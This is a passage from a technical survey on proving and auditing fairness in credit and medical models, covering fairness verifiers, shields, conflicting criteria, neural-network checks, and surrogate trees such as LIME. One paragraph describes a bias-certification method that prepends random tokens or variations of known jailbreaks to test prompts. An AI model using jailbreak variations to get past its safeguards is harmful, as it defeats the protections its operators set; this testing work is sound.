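Across all ages, the three probabilities are 0.41, 0.93 and 0.09, which gives an approval rate of 43%. With these figures for both age groups, the tree looks perfectly fair because it does not use age. But older people in the example are less fit and earn more. With separate probabilities for each age group, the approval rate is 72% for people under 40 and about 19% for the rest (the paper gives 18%). The solver computes both results correctly, but the first calculation wrongly assumes that the probabilities are the same for both age groups.

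Justicia can also search for the groups that a classifier treats best and worst. Ten yes-or-no protected attributes produce 1,024 combined groups, and checking each separately is slow. Justicia instead has the solver set the protected attributes before the other variables take their random values, which finds the most favoured group directly. Negating the formula finds the least favoured. But in its basic form, this search uses the same probabilities for every group, which is the assumption that hid the bias in the insurance example.

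| | FairSquare | VeriFair | Justicia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | no wrong verdicts | wrong with probability at most Δ | exact rate for the formula, plus a bound on errors from estimating probabilities |
| Needs | the program's code, with no unbounded loops | the ability to run the program and generate applicants | a logical formula and a probability for each variable |
| Scale | 32 of 39 small problems | all 39, and networks with millions of parameters | combinations of many protected attributes |

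Ghosh and colleagues report that Justicia is faster and more accurate than the other two tools, which they say cannot handle combined groups. Bastani and colleagues consider extending VeriFair to several groups straightforward. For a large neural network, VeriFair seems the only practical choice of the three, since the other two must first express the whole network in logic.

### The loan rule with different applicants

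All three guarantees hold relative to a population model, and the bank's loan rule from the first section shows how much they depend on that model. The bank approves a loan when i + j − g ≥ 4, where i and j are the applicant's income and job bands and g is their group. Suppose group 1's approval rate must be at least 80% of group 0's, as in a US guideline on discrimination in hiring.

With uniform bands, the approval rates are 60% and 40%, as before, and the rule fails with a ratio of 0.67. If group 1 applicants are instead spread evenly over the 15 combinations with i + j ≥ 4, and group 0 is unchanged, the bank approves 10 of the 15 combinations, or 67% of group 1. The ratio rises to 1.11 and the rule passes.

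The bank's rule is the same under both population models, but its unequal treatment affects more people under the second. There, the bank refuses a third of group 1 applicants because of their group, compared with 20% under the first.

The second population is plausible. If people in group 1 know that the bank is strict with them, those with weak applications may stop applying. The bank's past discrimination would then improve its result in the fairness test.

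A fairer rule can also do worse on a test that protects both groups. If the bank ignored the group and approved everyone with i + j ≥ 4, then under the second model it would approve all of group 1 and 60% of group 0, so the test would reject this rule and accept the discriminatory one.

A verifier could report the condition its verdict depends on, which would be more useful than a verdict for one population. If 60% of group 0 get a loan, the bank's rule passes when at least 48% of group 1 applicants have bands that add up to 5 or more. A regulator could compare that figure with the bank's records.

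Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest that a government agency could publish a population model, based on data such as a census, and that companies would have to prove their programs fair against it. This would stop a company from choosing a population model that favours its program. But a census describes residents, and the people who apply to a particular bank may be quite different.

A surrogate model can also mislead an auditor about approval rates. The rate it predicts for a group is wrong by at most the share of that group on which it disagrees with the original. The surrogate that ignores group membership reaches this limit when the bands are uniform. It predicts a 60% approval rate for group 1 instead of 40%, and an auditor who relied on it would find no disparity.

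### Monitoring and correcting decisions in use

When nobody has a reliable population model, an auditor can use the decisions themselves. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) use a set of records to test whether the disparity for a group exceeds a stated tolerance. They offer two tests. The first limits the risk of accusing an acceptable system, so it suits a formal finding against a company. The second misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, so it suits early warnings. A system may be unfair even if the first test finds no violation, because there may be too few records to detect one. Both tests also assume that the records are independent draws from one unchanging population.

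VeriFair can run on real applicants as they arrive, and the monitors described in the first section keep a running estimate with an error margin. But a monitor only reports a problem, and by then the system may have treated many people unfairly.

A fairness shield goes further and changes decisions. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a website that shows each visitor one advertisement, from either company A or company B. The companies pay the same, so each should get half of the visitors, but the website tolerates a share between 40% and 60%. The shield tracks the shares but enforces these limits only after an initial period, because the shares vary widely when there have been few visitors. Even if the website tossed a fair coin for each visitor, A's share after ten visitors would be outside the limits about a third of the time.

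The simplest shield acts only when the next decision would break a limit. If A has had 40 of the first 100 visitors and the website picks B for the next one, A's share would fall to 40/101, so the shield switches the decision to A. This keeps the share within the limits but may leave it at 40% indefinitely.

An energy shield intervenes at random, and more often as the share moves away from its target. One version changes a decision that favours the company already ahead with probability

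ζ(μ) = α|μ − κ|^β,

where μ is A's share so far, κ is the target, and α and β determine how steeply the probability rises. With κ = 0.5, α = 3 and β = 2, the shield changes such a decision 3% of the time when A's share is 60%, and 27% of the time when it is 80%. Cano and colleagues prove that shields of this type can keep the share within the tolerated range with high probability and also bring it to a target in the long run, if the function is steep enough. They also give a procedure for finding the shield that interferes least.

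Suppose the website picks A 70% of the time. The shield in this example is too weak. It changes about 5% of all decisions, and A's share settles at about 65%. Any shield must change at least 10% of decisions to bring the share down to 60%, and at least 20% to bring it down to 50%. If the website is already fair, an energy shield gradually stops intervening.

The shield can also estimate the website's preference from its decisions. If this preference changes, for example because the website retrains its software, the shield still helps, but its guarantees are weaker. Cano and colleagues also extend the method to differences in approval rates between groups.

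Changing a decision does very little harm in advertising, but in lending it means the bank refuses someone it would have approved, or approves someone who may not be able to repay, because of decisions about earlier applicants. Two identical people who apply a week apart may get different answers. A deterministic shield changes the decision for whoever applies when the rate reaches its limit, while an energy shield selects the affected applicants at random. Both shields secure fairness between groups by giving up some equal treatment of similar individuals, which the next section covers.

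### Criteria that conflict

Approval rates are only one way to compare groups. A lender might instead want to approve the same share of creditworthy people in each group, refuse the same share of people who would default, or see the same repayment rate among those it approves. A lender generally cannot satisfy all of these criteria at once, though each sounds reasonable.

Let p be the share of a group who would repay a loan, called the base rate. Let t be the share of those people whom the lender approves, f the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves, and v the share of approved applicants who repay. Out of all applicants in the group, the lender approves a fraction pt who repay and a fraction (1 − p)f who default. By definition, v = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), and rearranging gives

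f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If two groups have the same t and v but different base rates, f must differ. The exceptions are a lender that never approves a defaulter and one that never approves anyone who would repay. Here is an example with 100 applicants in each group:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 60 | 40 |
| Approved and repay | 48 | 32 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay (v) | 80% | 80% |
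| Share of creditworthy applicants approved (t) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of would-be defaulters approved (f) | 30% | 13% |

A defaulter from group 0 is more than twice as likely to get a loan as one from group 1. The lender could equalise these chances by approving ten more defaulters from group 1, but then only 64% of approved applicants in group 1 would repay. Equal approval rates also conflict with the other criteria. If t and f are the same in both groups and the base rates differ, the approval rates can be equal only when t = f, so the lender's decisions are unrelated to who repays.

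Alexandra Chouldechova derived the formula above in 2016. In the same year, during the dispute over the COMPAS score described later, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. Both results concern exact equality. If small differences between groups are allowed and the base rates are close, a rule may be able to meet several criteria at once.

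A specification can contain requirements that no realistic program can meet together. If an authority required equal t, f and v for groups with base rates of 60% and 40%, a verifier would correctly reject every realistic lending program, and developers might waste a long time looking for a fault in their code. A solver can detect the conflict before anyone writes a program, as it can with the conflicting articles of a benefit law, but it can't determine which requirement to drop. That choice depends on whom each error harms. Creditworthy people whom the bank refuses have reason to care about t, while those who worry about people falling into debt may care more about f.

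The choice of criterion also determines what the population model must contain. Comparing approval rates requires only a description of the applicants. The other criteria require knowing who would repay, or who is qualified for a job, which is much harder to establish. Albarghouthi and colleagues tested FairSquare with two definitions of "qualified", one that counted everybody and one that counted everybody aged 18 or over. A bank has better data, but it observes repayment only for the people it approved. If it has wrongly refused creditworthy members of group 1 for years, its records can't show that they would have repaid. The base rate in the specification may then result from the discrimination that the proof is supposed to detect.

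## Credit models and the equal treatment of similar applicants

Strict individual fairness requires a credit model to give the same decision to any two applicants who differ only in protected attributes such as sex. A bank can approve men and women at equal rates and still refuse a woman it would have approved if she were a man. Checking the requirement needs no population model, because one pair of such applicants who receive different decisions refutes it, however rare such people are. Most research on this check uses small neural networks trained on public data about borrowers, bank customers and incomes.

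### Two copies of one network

A ReLU unit, the most common building block in these networks, computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive. Otherwise the unit outputs 0, and researchers call it inactive. Suppose a lender's network has a single ReLU unit h. It reads an income score x from 0 to 10 and a group g, which is 0 or 1, and computes

h = max(0, x − 2g − 3), y = h − 1.

The lender approves the loan if y > 0. A verifier writes the network down twice, with the same income but different groups, and asks a solver for different decisions:

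- group 0: y₀ = max(0, x − 3) − 1
- group 1: y₁ = max(0, x − 5) − 1
- input domain: 0 ≤ x ≤ 10
- violation: y₀ > 0 and y₁ ≤ 0, or y₀ ≤ 0 and y₁ > 0

Apart from the two "max" functions, this is ordinary algebra. The solver removes them by considering each combination of active and inactive units separately.

| Unit active for | Incomes | y₀ | y₁ | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither group | 0 ≤ x ≤ 3 | −1 | −1 | never |
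| group 0 only | 3 < x ≤ 5 | x − 4 | −1 | 4 < x ≤ 5 |
| both groups | 5 < x ≤ 10 | x − 4 | x − 6 | 5 < x ≤ 6 |

The remaining combination, active for group 1 only, cannot occur because it would need an income both above 5 and at most 3. The counterexamples are therefore all incomes above 4 and up to 6, where the lender approves members of group 0 and refuses members of group 1.

With n units, the two copies have up to 4ⁿ combinations, which is more than 10⁶⁰ for a network of 100 units. Solvers skip most of them, but in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can ever produce an output of a given kind, such as an approval. The fairness question is at least as hard, because one can take any network and add a protected attribute that forces a refusal when it is 0 and does nothing when it is 1. The new network treats the two groups unequally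 exactly when the original approves somebody. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly, though particular networks may be easy.

### Verdicts on 25 networks

*Fairify* makes the search manageable by dividing the input domain into partitions, such as applicants in their eighties who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Within a small partition, many units are always inactive and can be removed.

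In the one-unit network, for example, the weighted sum x − 2g − 3 is never positive for incomes from 0 to 3. Removing the unit leaves a constant score of −1, so the partition is fair. For incomes from 7 to 10, the sum lies between 2 and 7, so the unit is always active, the score is at least 1, and everyone gets a loan. Only the partition from 3 to 7, where the sum ranges from −2 to 4, still needs a solver.

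*Fairify* uses this kind of interval arithmetic to find inactive units, then checks the remaining units one at a time with the solver. The solver has 100 seconds for each pruned partition. If that fails, *Fairify* also removes units that stayed inactive for 1,000 simulated applicants and whose values look low enough. A certificate obtained after this last step holds for the pruned network, so the lender would have to use that network instead of the original.

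The tests covered 25 networks, 16 of them from the data-science website Kaggle. The time limit was 30 minutes per network, with another hour and smaller partitions for the six that remained undecided.

| Data and protected attribute | Networks | Neurons | Violated | Undecided | Partitions settled in the first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8 | 35–318 | 8 | 0 | 3–100% |
| German Credit, sex | 5 | 23–138 | 4 | 1 | 1–100% |
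| Adult census, race | 12 | 10–221 | 10 | 2 | 0–5% |

Without pruning, the same solver settled one of the 25 networks when given 30 hours for each, and partitioning alone did not help. *Fairify* is faster, but it did not certify any of the 25 over its whole domain. A violation can be found in a single partition, but certifying a network requires verifying every partition, and the Adult data has 16,000. At the average time per partition for one undecided Adult network, checking them all in sequence would take more than three weeks.

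Partial results can still be useful. For one German Credit network, *Fairify* certified 199 of 201 partitions and found violations in the other two, so a lender could send applicants from those two to a human reviewer. But the network's accuracy was 70.7%, and approving everyone would be about as accurate, because about 70% of the people in that data set are good credit risks. The network may have passed in so many partitions because it approves nearly every applicant.

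The counterexamples can describe unusual people, such as two 89-year-olds who each work 59 hours a week, a pair found for a network trained on the Adult data set. *Fairify* describes them as differing in race, but in the data set's usual column order, the entry that changes is sex.

### Applicants who are almost alike

Few real applicants differ only in a protected attribute, so a fairness requirement can also allow small differences in other attributes. *Fairify*, for instance, can let ages differ by up to five years. This makes the requirement much stricter, because a woman of 30 must then get the same decision as a man of 35, who must get the same decision as a woman of 40, and so on. A network can satisfy this only by ignoring age. If every attribute could vary a little, and small steps linked all applicants, the network would have to give everybody the same answer. In the tests with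 one relaxed attribute, *Fairify* found violations in 21 networks for one set of queries and 22 for another.

One way out is to limit how much the score may change and let decisions differ. Benussi, Patane and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, compute

δ_max = max |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all pairs with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε,

where f is the network's score, d measures how different two applicants are, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as similar. Applicants several steps apart may now have quite different scores, because the permitted gaps add up.

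They turn this into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the unit in the example, whose weighted sum z lies between −5 and 7, a standard encoding uses a switch b that is 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 7b, h ≤ z + 5(1 − b).

These constraints force h = z when b = 1 and h = 0 when b = 0. Benussi and colleagues enclose curved functions between straight segments, so their computed gap can be too large but never too small. The optimiser also keeps a lower and an upper bound while running, so stopping it early still gives a valid, if looser, guarantee. The main experiments used networks with up to four layers of 64 units and a time limit of 180 seconds.

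For two applicants with equal incomes, the one-unit network's scores differ by at most 2. The gap reaches 2 at every income from 5 upwards, including 9, where both applicants get a loan. A small gap can also separate an approval from a refusal, as with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and a cut-off of 0.5.

A lender could make every gap thousands of times smaller, without changing any decision, by dividing the score by 10,000 before the final step that converts it into a probability. This makes one of the paper's main results hard to interpret. Networks with more than one hidden layer, trained with a method that penalises large gaps, had certified gaps that were on average 78,598 times smaller than those of networks that lacked the sensitive attributes. When Zhang and Sun (2025) tried the method on German Credit in *Correct-By-Construction*, changing an applicant's age changed the prediction for 16.5%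 of test cases, compared with 11.5% after ordinary training.

Another way to keep the problem small is to check only inputs close to those of real applicants. *FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2024) changes a person's protected attribute, lets the numerical attributes vary slightly, and computes the exact set of scores the network can then produce. It does this for 100 people from the data for each of nine networks, which have 11 to 202 neurons, and reports the share of people whose prediction provably stays the same.

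When the other attributes were held fixed, the shares were 74% to 89%. For an attribute with two values, such as sex in these data, running the network a second time is enough to check this, without a proof. The score is also an estimate from a sample. A result of 89 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 81% to 94%, so the three Adult networks' scores of 87%, 88% and 89% are too close to rank them.

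To debias the Adult networks, Tumlin and colleagues retrained them against a second network that tried to guess a person's sex from the predictions. All three measures of group fairness improved and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points, but the individual fairness scores generally got worse. The researchers suspect that debiasing works on the training data but fails in the regions between those points. A simpler explanation may be that the networks equalise rates by using sex to compensate for other differences, which individual fairness forbids. One of the salary programs in the previous section did this.

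### Listing every counterexample

For small ensembles of decision trees, a verifier can list every violation instead of finding only a single counterexample. This is possible because each tree divides applicants into a finite number of boxes, such as "aged 30 to 45, working more than 40 hours", and gives everyone in a box the same vote.

In *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, Gisolfi (2022) produced such lists for ensembles of ten trees that predict income from the Adult data with 81% to 84% accuracy. The method writes two copies of the ensemble as one logical formula, and a solver searches for two people who differ only in the chosen attributes and receive sufficiently different votes. Each time the solver finds two such people, the method adds a condition that rules out their pair of boxes, and the solver searches again. The list is complete when the solver proves that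 no pair remains.

In the example that Gisolfi analyses most closely, the two people in a pair may differ in race and sex, and their vote counts must differ by at least six out of ten. A difference of six always reverses the majority, because one person has at most four votes and the other at least six. A pair with four and six votes also gets opposite predictions, but it is not on the list of pairs because the counts differ by only two. The list is complete for the property as specified, which is narrower than equal treatment.

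It contains 8,582 pairs of boxes in which a Black woman does worse than an otherwise identical white man, and 49 in which she does better. Between white women and white men, the counts are 1,386 and 25. These counts don't show how many people are affected, because an ensemble that divides one region finely will produce many small boxes, most of which may contain no applicants. When Gisolfi looked up 40,700 test records in lists of known violations, between 1 and 303 records matched, depending on the ensemble. The lookups added about a quarter of a second in total, so a lender could run them on every application.

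Such a list can serve as an explanation for a single applicant. If she falls into a listed box, the entry shows which change of race or sex would have altered the vote, and for which ages, incomes and hours this is true. Unlike a local surrogate, the entry is exact. As an explanation of the whole model, the list is no easier to read than the trees, because it has thousands of boxes with a dozen attributes each. Gisolfi therefore draws a diagram with an arrow between each pair of groups, whose width shows the net number of violations. The diagram is quick to read, but it leaves out the conditions under which each violation occurs.

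A list is a better explanation when a short rule generates it. For example, the rule i + j = 4 generates the list of the five unequal cells in the bank's loan table.

Many of the listed people could not exist, such as someone recorded as married who is below the legal age for marriage. Gisolfi suggests adding rules to exclude such cases, or searching only near the training data. In a small experiment, searching only near the training data left violations more evenly balanced between groups. But it also removes protection from applicants unlike the people in the data, who may need it most.

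### Building fairness in

Verifiers often find violations or run out of time, so much of the work in 2025 and 2026 tries to produce networks that are fair from the start. Zhang and Sun begin with a network that *Fairify* can certify and then train it in a way meant to keep it fair. Their algorithm sometimes replaces a person's recorded sex or race with another value. It sets the probability of each replacement so that the effects of the different values on the network's weights cancel out on average.

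Their networks had five hidden layers with 124 units in total, and they also tried one with about 8.4 million parameters. Training took only 2% longer than usual on the Adult data. In the tests, changing the protected attribute never changed a prediction, and the cost in accuracy was mostly small:

| Data | Ordinary training | Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Bank Marketing | 89.0% | 88.5% |
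| German Credit | 75.5% | 75.0–75.5% |
| COMPAS records | 72.5% | 67.8% |

The paper calls the finished networks provably fair, but its central theorem shows only that an update preserves fairness in expectation. A particular training run can still drift, and even a small probability of drift means that fairness is not proved for every applicant. The certificates for the starting networks are sound but not very informative. The starting network for Adult had an accuracy of 75.4%, about what a model gets by predicting a low income for everybody. Running a verifier to completion on the finished network would show whether it is fair, but this may not be feasible.

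*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) changes the network's design to make the final proof easier. A large network computes intermediate values, and two much simpler models set a lower and an upper limit for each of them. Any value outside its limits moves to the nearest limit before the last layer uses it. If the limits alone ensure that changing a protected attribute changes the score by at most ε, the guarantee holds whatever values the large network computes. The solver doesn't have to examine the large network, so making that network larger doesn't make the proof harder.

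Training alternates between finding a pair that violates the property and adjusting the weights to remove the violation. The guarantee covers the whole input domain, but it holds only once the solver proves that no such pair is left. The limits may be tighter than fairness requires, which can reduce accuracy, although Francobaldi and colleagues report results competitive with methods designed for a single property.

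A lender that already has an unfair network may prefer to repair it. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) take a set of applicants whom the network treats unfairly and compute bounds on the network's internal values for everyone similar to them. They train the earlier layers to narrow these bounds, then use a mixed-integer program to find a last layer that gives each applicant in the set the same decision as everyone similar to that applicant.

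Simple interval bounds would force unnecessarily large changes. In the paper's small example, the score is 1 − 0.1(h₁ + h₂), and its true minimum is −0.6. Interval bounds give −1.8 because they assume both units can reach their maximum of 14 for the same applicant, which is impossible. Ma and colleagues therefore use bounds that track how the units depend on the inputs.

The proof covers only the repaired applicants and those similar to them. Elsewhere the improvement was observed but not proved. On average, unfairness fell by 96% across the full data sets and by 93% across the input space, compared with 71% and 73% for the best earlier method.

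### When other attributes carry the protected one

A much easier way to meet the strict requirement is to withhold a person's sex from the network. Such a network passes trivially, whatever its size, as with age in the German triage model.

Critics of individual fairness see this as its main weakness. Suppose the lender in the first example replaces g with p, which is 1 for part-time workers. If half of the women and a tenth of the men work part-time, the network passes the check even though it still penalises women far more often than men.

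The usual reply is to widen the specification, so that people who differ in part-time work also count as similar. Benussi and colleagues do this with distances learned from data, which give little weight to differences that correlate with sex or race. They trained networks without the sensitive attributes and found that, at a tolerance of 0.25, the bound on the gap between similar people's outputs exceeded 0.5 for every network. A gap that large always crosses a cut-off of 0.5, so the method could not rule out opposite decisions.

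If the specification is widened to count full-time and part-time workers as alike, they must get the same decision, and the lender cannot use part-time work at all, even where it helps to predict who can repay. A lender that wants to keep the attribute could also compare approval rates between groups, which would show the disparity but not whether it is justified.

Correlations also make it unclear what "changing only the sex" means. In the Adult data, this change turns a record marked "husband" and "male" into one marked "husband" and "female". German Credit combines sex and marital status in a single attribute, with one category for single men and another for women who are divorced, separated or married. Changing the sex in such a record can therefore change the marital status too.

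### Who decides which applicants are similar

Every method in this section depends on a judgement about which differences between applicants are relevant. Two applicants might have the same income and savings, but one spent three years out of work to care for a child. A network that penalises the gap is unfair if the specification treats the two as similar, but it may receive a certificate if the specification doesn't. The solver cannot determine which specification is right, and the word "proved" can make a contested moral choice look like a technical result.

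Supporters answer that lenders make this choice anyway, and that a formal specification at least lets others see and dispute it. A regulator can strike out a line that treats career breaks as relevant, but has much more trouble finding the same assumption in a network's weights. This argument is strongest for simple measures with a visible weight for each attribute. It is weaker for a distance learned from data, and weaker still for one computed by a second neural network, which Benussi and colleagues concede is harder to interpret.

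It also helps to report results for several definitions of similarity, so that people with different views can find the result that matters to them. Gisolfi tested ten ensembles against 28 choices of which attributes may differ. When only sex could differ, the largest share of trees that changed their votes ranged from 30% to 60% across the ensembles. When race could differ as well, the range was 50% to 80%.

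### Bias certificates for language models

A language model that reads loan applications has billions of parameters and accepts any text, which is far beyond what these solvers can handle. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), Isha Chaudhary and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee instead. They take a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention and put the same randomly drawn text in front of each. The added text may be random tokens, or a mixture or variation of known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An automatic test then checks whether the responses to the set show bias.

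After many draws, the certificate gives a range for the probability that a new set from the same distribution would receive unbiased responses. Suppose a bank draws 50 letters at random, submits each in a man's and a woman's name, and finds no difference in the model's recommendations. The bank can then be 95% confident that the model treats at least 92.9% of such pairs equally. If two of the 50 pairs differ, the range is 86.3% to 99.5%. To show that at least 99.9% of pairs get equal treatment, the bank would need about 3,700 pairs with no differences.

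The method works for a model of any size because it only needs the responses. But the guarantee is about a rate, so even a perfect result on 50 pairs is consistent with unequal treatment of one pair in fifteen. The guarantee applies only to prompts drawn at random from the distribution the tester chose, so it does not cover someone searching for a harmful prompt. It also depends on the bias test, which may miss a difference in tone or reasoning. Replacing "she" with "he" in a letter that mentions maternity leave creates an impossible applicant, like the female husband in the Adult data.

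A refused applicant can't tell from the certificate whether her letter was one of the exceptions. To find out, the bank would have to change the name on that letter and run the model again, several times if its answers vary.

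## A decision tree fitted to a medical risk model

To find out how a credit model reaches its decisions, people usually fit a surrogate, because a proof that the model treats similar applicants alike does not describe how it makes them. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fitted a small decision tree to a model that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes. Unlike the hand-drawn triage trees, which came from written guidelines, this tree imitates a model that researchers can query as often as they like, so they can measure the tree's fidelity.

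The model is a random forest, a kind of tree ensemble. It labels patients as being at high or low risk of diabetes using 384 features, including diagnoses, prescriptions and age. The researchers trained it on 404 patients of one healthcare provider and tested it on another 174. It predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of diabetes patients whom the model flags with the share of flagged patients who have diabetes. Labelling every patient high risk would score about 0.21, because 11.8% of the patients had diabetes.

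### Growing the tree

The algorithm needs no access to the inside of the forest:

1. It fits a mixture of bell curves to the training data. Each component of the mixture describes one type of patient, with a mean and a spread for every feature, so the algorithm can draw artificial patients from it.
2. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf, which gives everyone the forest's most common label.
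3. For each leaf, it draws artificial patients who meet all the conditions on the path to that leaf, and has the forest label them. For the diabetes model it drew 1,000 at a time.
4. It looks for the feature and threshold that best separate the patients labelled high risk from those labelled low risk.
5. It splits the leaf where this helps most, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the tree reaches a chosen size or no split helps.

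"Best" in step 4 means the largest drop in impurity. For the patients who satisfy conditions C, impurity is

H(C) = Pr[C] × (1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²),

where f is the forest and the sum runs over the two labels. Suppose that 40% of patients reach a leaf and the forest labels half of them high risk. The impurity is 0.4 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0.2. If a split at age 50 produces two equal halves, one with 80% high risk and the other with 20%, each half has an impurity of 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064, and the total falls by 0.072. A split on smoking that gives 60% and 40% would lower it by only 0.008, so the algorithm chooses age.

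The artificial patients matter most deep in the tree. Five levels of even splits would leave about 13 of the 404 real patients in each leaf, too few to choose a threshold reliably. An older method, born-again trees, also generates artificial patients, but it draws them from the whole population and discards those who don't reach the leaf. If one patient in a thousand reaches it, getting 1,000 usable patients takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues avoid this by drawing only from the part of each bell curve that meets the conditions for reaching the leaf.

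They also prove that, with enough samples, the fitted tree approaches the tree that the same procedure would build with unlimited queries. The theorem does not limit how much that tree differs from the forest. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so it sorts patients into 16 groups and gives everyone in a group the same label, while the forest may draw much finer distinctions.

### The user study and the patients with nail fungus

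At every size tested, the extracted trees had higher fidelity to the diabetes forest than born-again trees or trees fitted only to the forest's labels for real patients. Fidelity here is the F1 score, with the forest's labels treated as correct. On prostate cancer data, the tree extracted from a random forest scored 0.90, compared with 0.82 for a tree fitted only to real patients. On breast cancer data, the two were almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.95.

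For the user study, Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered five questions about the diabetes model using a 31-node tree, and five similar ones using a list of if-then-else rules. One question was which patients a hospital should help to stop smoking if it wanted to reduce diabetes. The students did at least as well with the tree, although it was much larger than the rule list. On a question about patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list.

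Someone can read a surrogate correctly and still be wrong about the original model. The researchers checked for this on four of the questions by querying the forest. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and the rule list's matched on three. Four questions is a small sample. The students stood in for data scientists, so the study doesn't show whether doctors could use the tree.

The tree's most useful result concerned people over 50 with high cholesterol. It labelled those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as nail fungus, as low risk and the rest as high risk. A physician said that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients who had them had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on lowering their risk. The data fit this explanation, since patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk of diabetes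 than those with one. A hospital that relied on the forest might withdraw preventive care from patients whose risk was low only because they had been receiving it.

A ranking of the forest's most influential features would not have revealed this, because none of these diagnoses was in the top 40. Abdominal pain, for example, was almost uncorrelated with high risk across all patients, but negatively correlated with it among those over 50 with high cholesterol. The researchers confirmed the pattern in the forest itself, so the finding does not depend on the tree's fidelity.

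A feature that is missing from the tree may still matter to the model. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted trees from ten forests that predicted students' grades on a 20-point scale, in a workshop version of the work titled *Interpretability via Model Extraction*. Gender appeared in seven of the trees. For the three forests whose trees left it out, the average predictions for male and female students still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points. Some of the difference may come from other features that vary with gender, but a reader of those three trees would have had no reason to investigate it.

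### TREPAN and networks that are easy to imitate

The idea of querying a model to grow a tree goes back to TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik applied to neural networks in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 real or generated cases before each split. It generates each feature separately, so it ignores correlations that the mixture of bell curves partly keeps. Its splits can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of: over 60, chest pain, high blood pressure". It stops when there is statistical confidence that each leaf contains only one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

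TREPAN first expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node. A node that 20% of cases reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.02. A node that 1% reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.005 and has to wait, possibly until the tree has hit its size limit. This is a sensible way to raise average fidelity, but it puts small groups last.

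On four data sets, the extracted trees had 9 to 12 internal nodes on average and fidelities of 86% to 96%. They also predicted better than trees trained directly on the data. On heart disease data, the networks were 84.5% accurate, the extracted trees 81.8%, and the directly trained trees 71.0%.

Another option is to change the network so that a small tree can imitate it. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, add a penalty during training:

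λ₁ Σ‖W‖₁ + λ₂ Σ‖WᵀW − I‖₁,

where W contains the weights of one layer and the sums run over the layers. The first term pushes most weights towards zero, so that each unit depends on few inputs, much as a tree tests one feature at a time. The second discourages units from all responding to the same inputs. For networks that predict whether patients return to hospital, the penalty raised the trees' fidelity from 81% to 92%, at settings chosen to preserve the network's predictive performance.

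Normally a smaller tree has lower fidelity. Here a stronger penalty simplifies the network as well, so the smallest trees are the most faithful. These are the results for the Adult census data:

| Penalty | Average tests per prediction | Fidelity | Cases on which ten trees all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 1.7 | 100% | 82% |
| medium | 16 | 98% | 88% |
| weak | 39 | 95% | 92% |

The last column compares trees from ten networks that started training from different random weights. The smallest trees match their networks almost perfectly, but the networks differ from one another more than these trees differ from their networks.

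A strong penalty can also keep a network from learning much. The tree fitted to one network trained to recognise poisonous mushrooms had a single test, for odour. Schaaf and colleagues consider this tree too simple to support conclusions about the network. But if the tree matches the network, it describes the network completely, and the problem is that the network has learned very little. The method also does not help an auditor who has to examine a finished model, because it requires training a new one.

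### LIME's explanation of a single prediction

A patient may care only about their own prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME for this purpose. It generates variations of the case, queries the model about each, and fits a linear model in which closer variations count for more. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

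where f is the original model, g is the linear surrogate, D is the distance between a variation z and the case x, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME also limits the number of features in g, so that people can read it.

Suppose a patient is 50 years old and a model's predicted risk changes with age as in this table, with everything else about the patient fixed:

| Age | Predicted risk | Weight if σ = 10 years | Weight if σ = 20 years |
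|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 30% | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 50% | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 70 | 30% | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The best line rises by about 0.7 percentage points per year of age with the narrower width and falls by 0.3 points per year with the wider one. At age 50 the two lines give risks of 40% and 42%, both close to the model's 40%. Neither line contains a calculation error, and they give similar risks for the patient, but they imply opposite effects of being older.

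Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. LIME can still expose obvious faults. One classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

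### Fidelity for different groups

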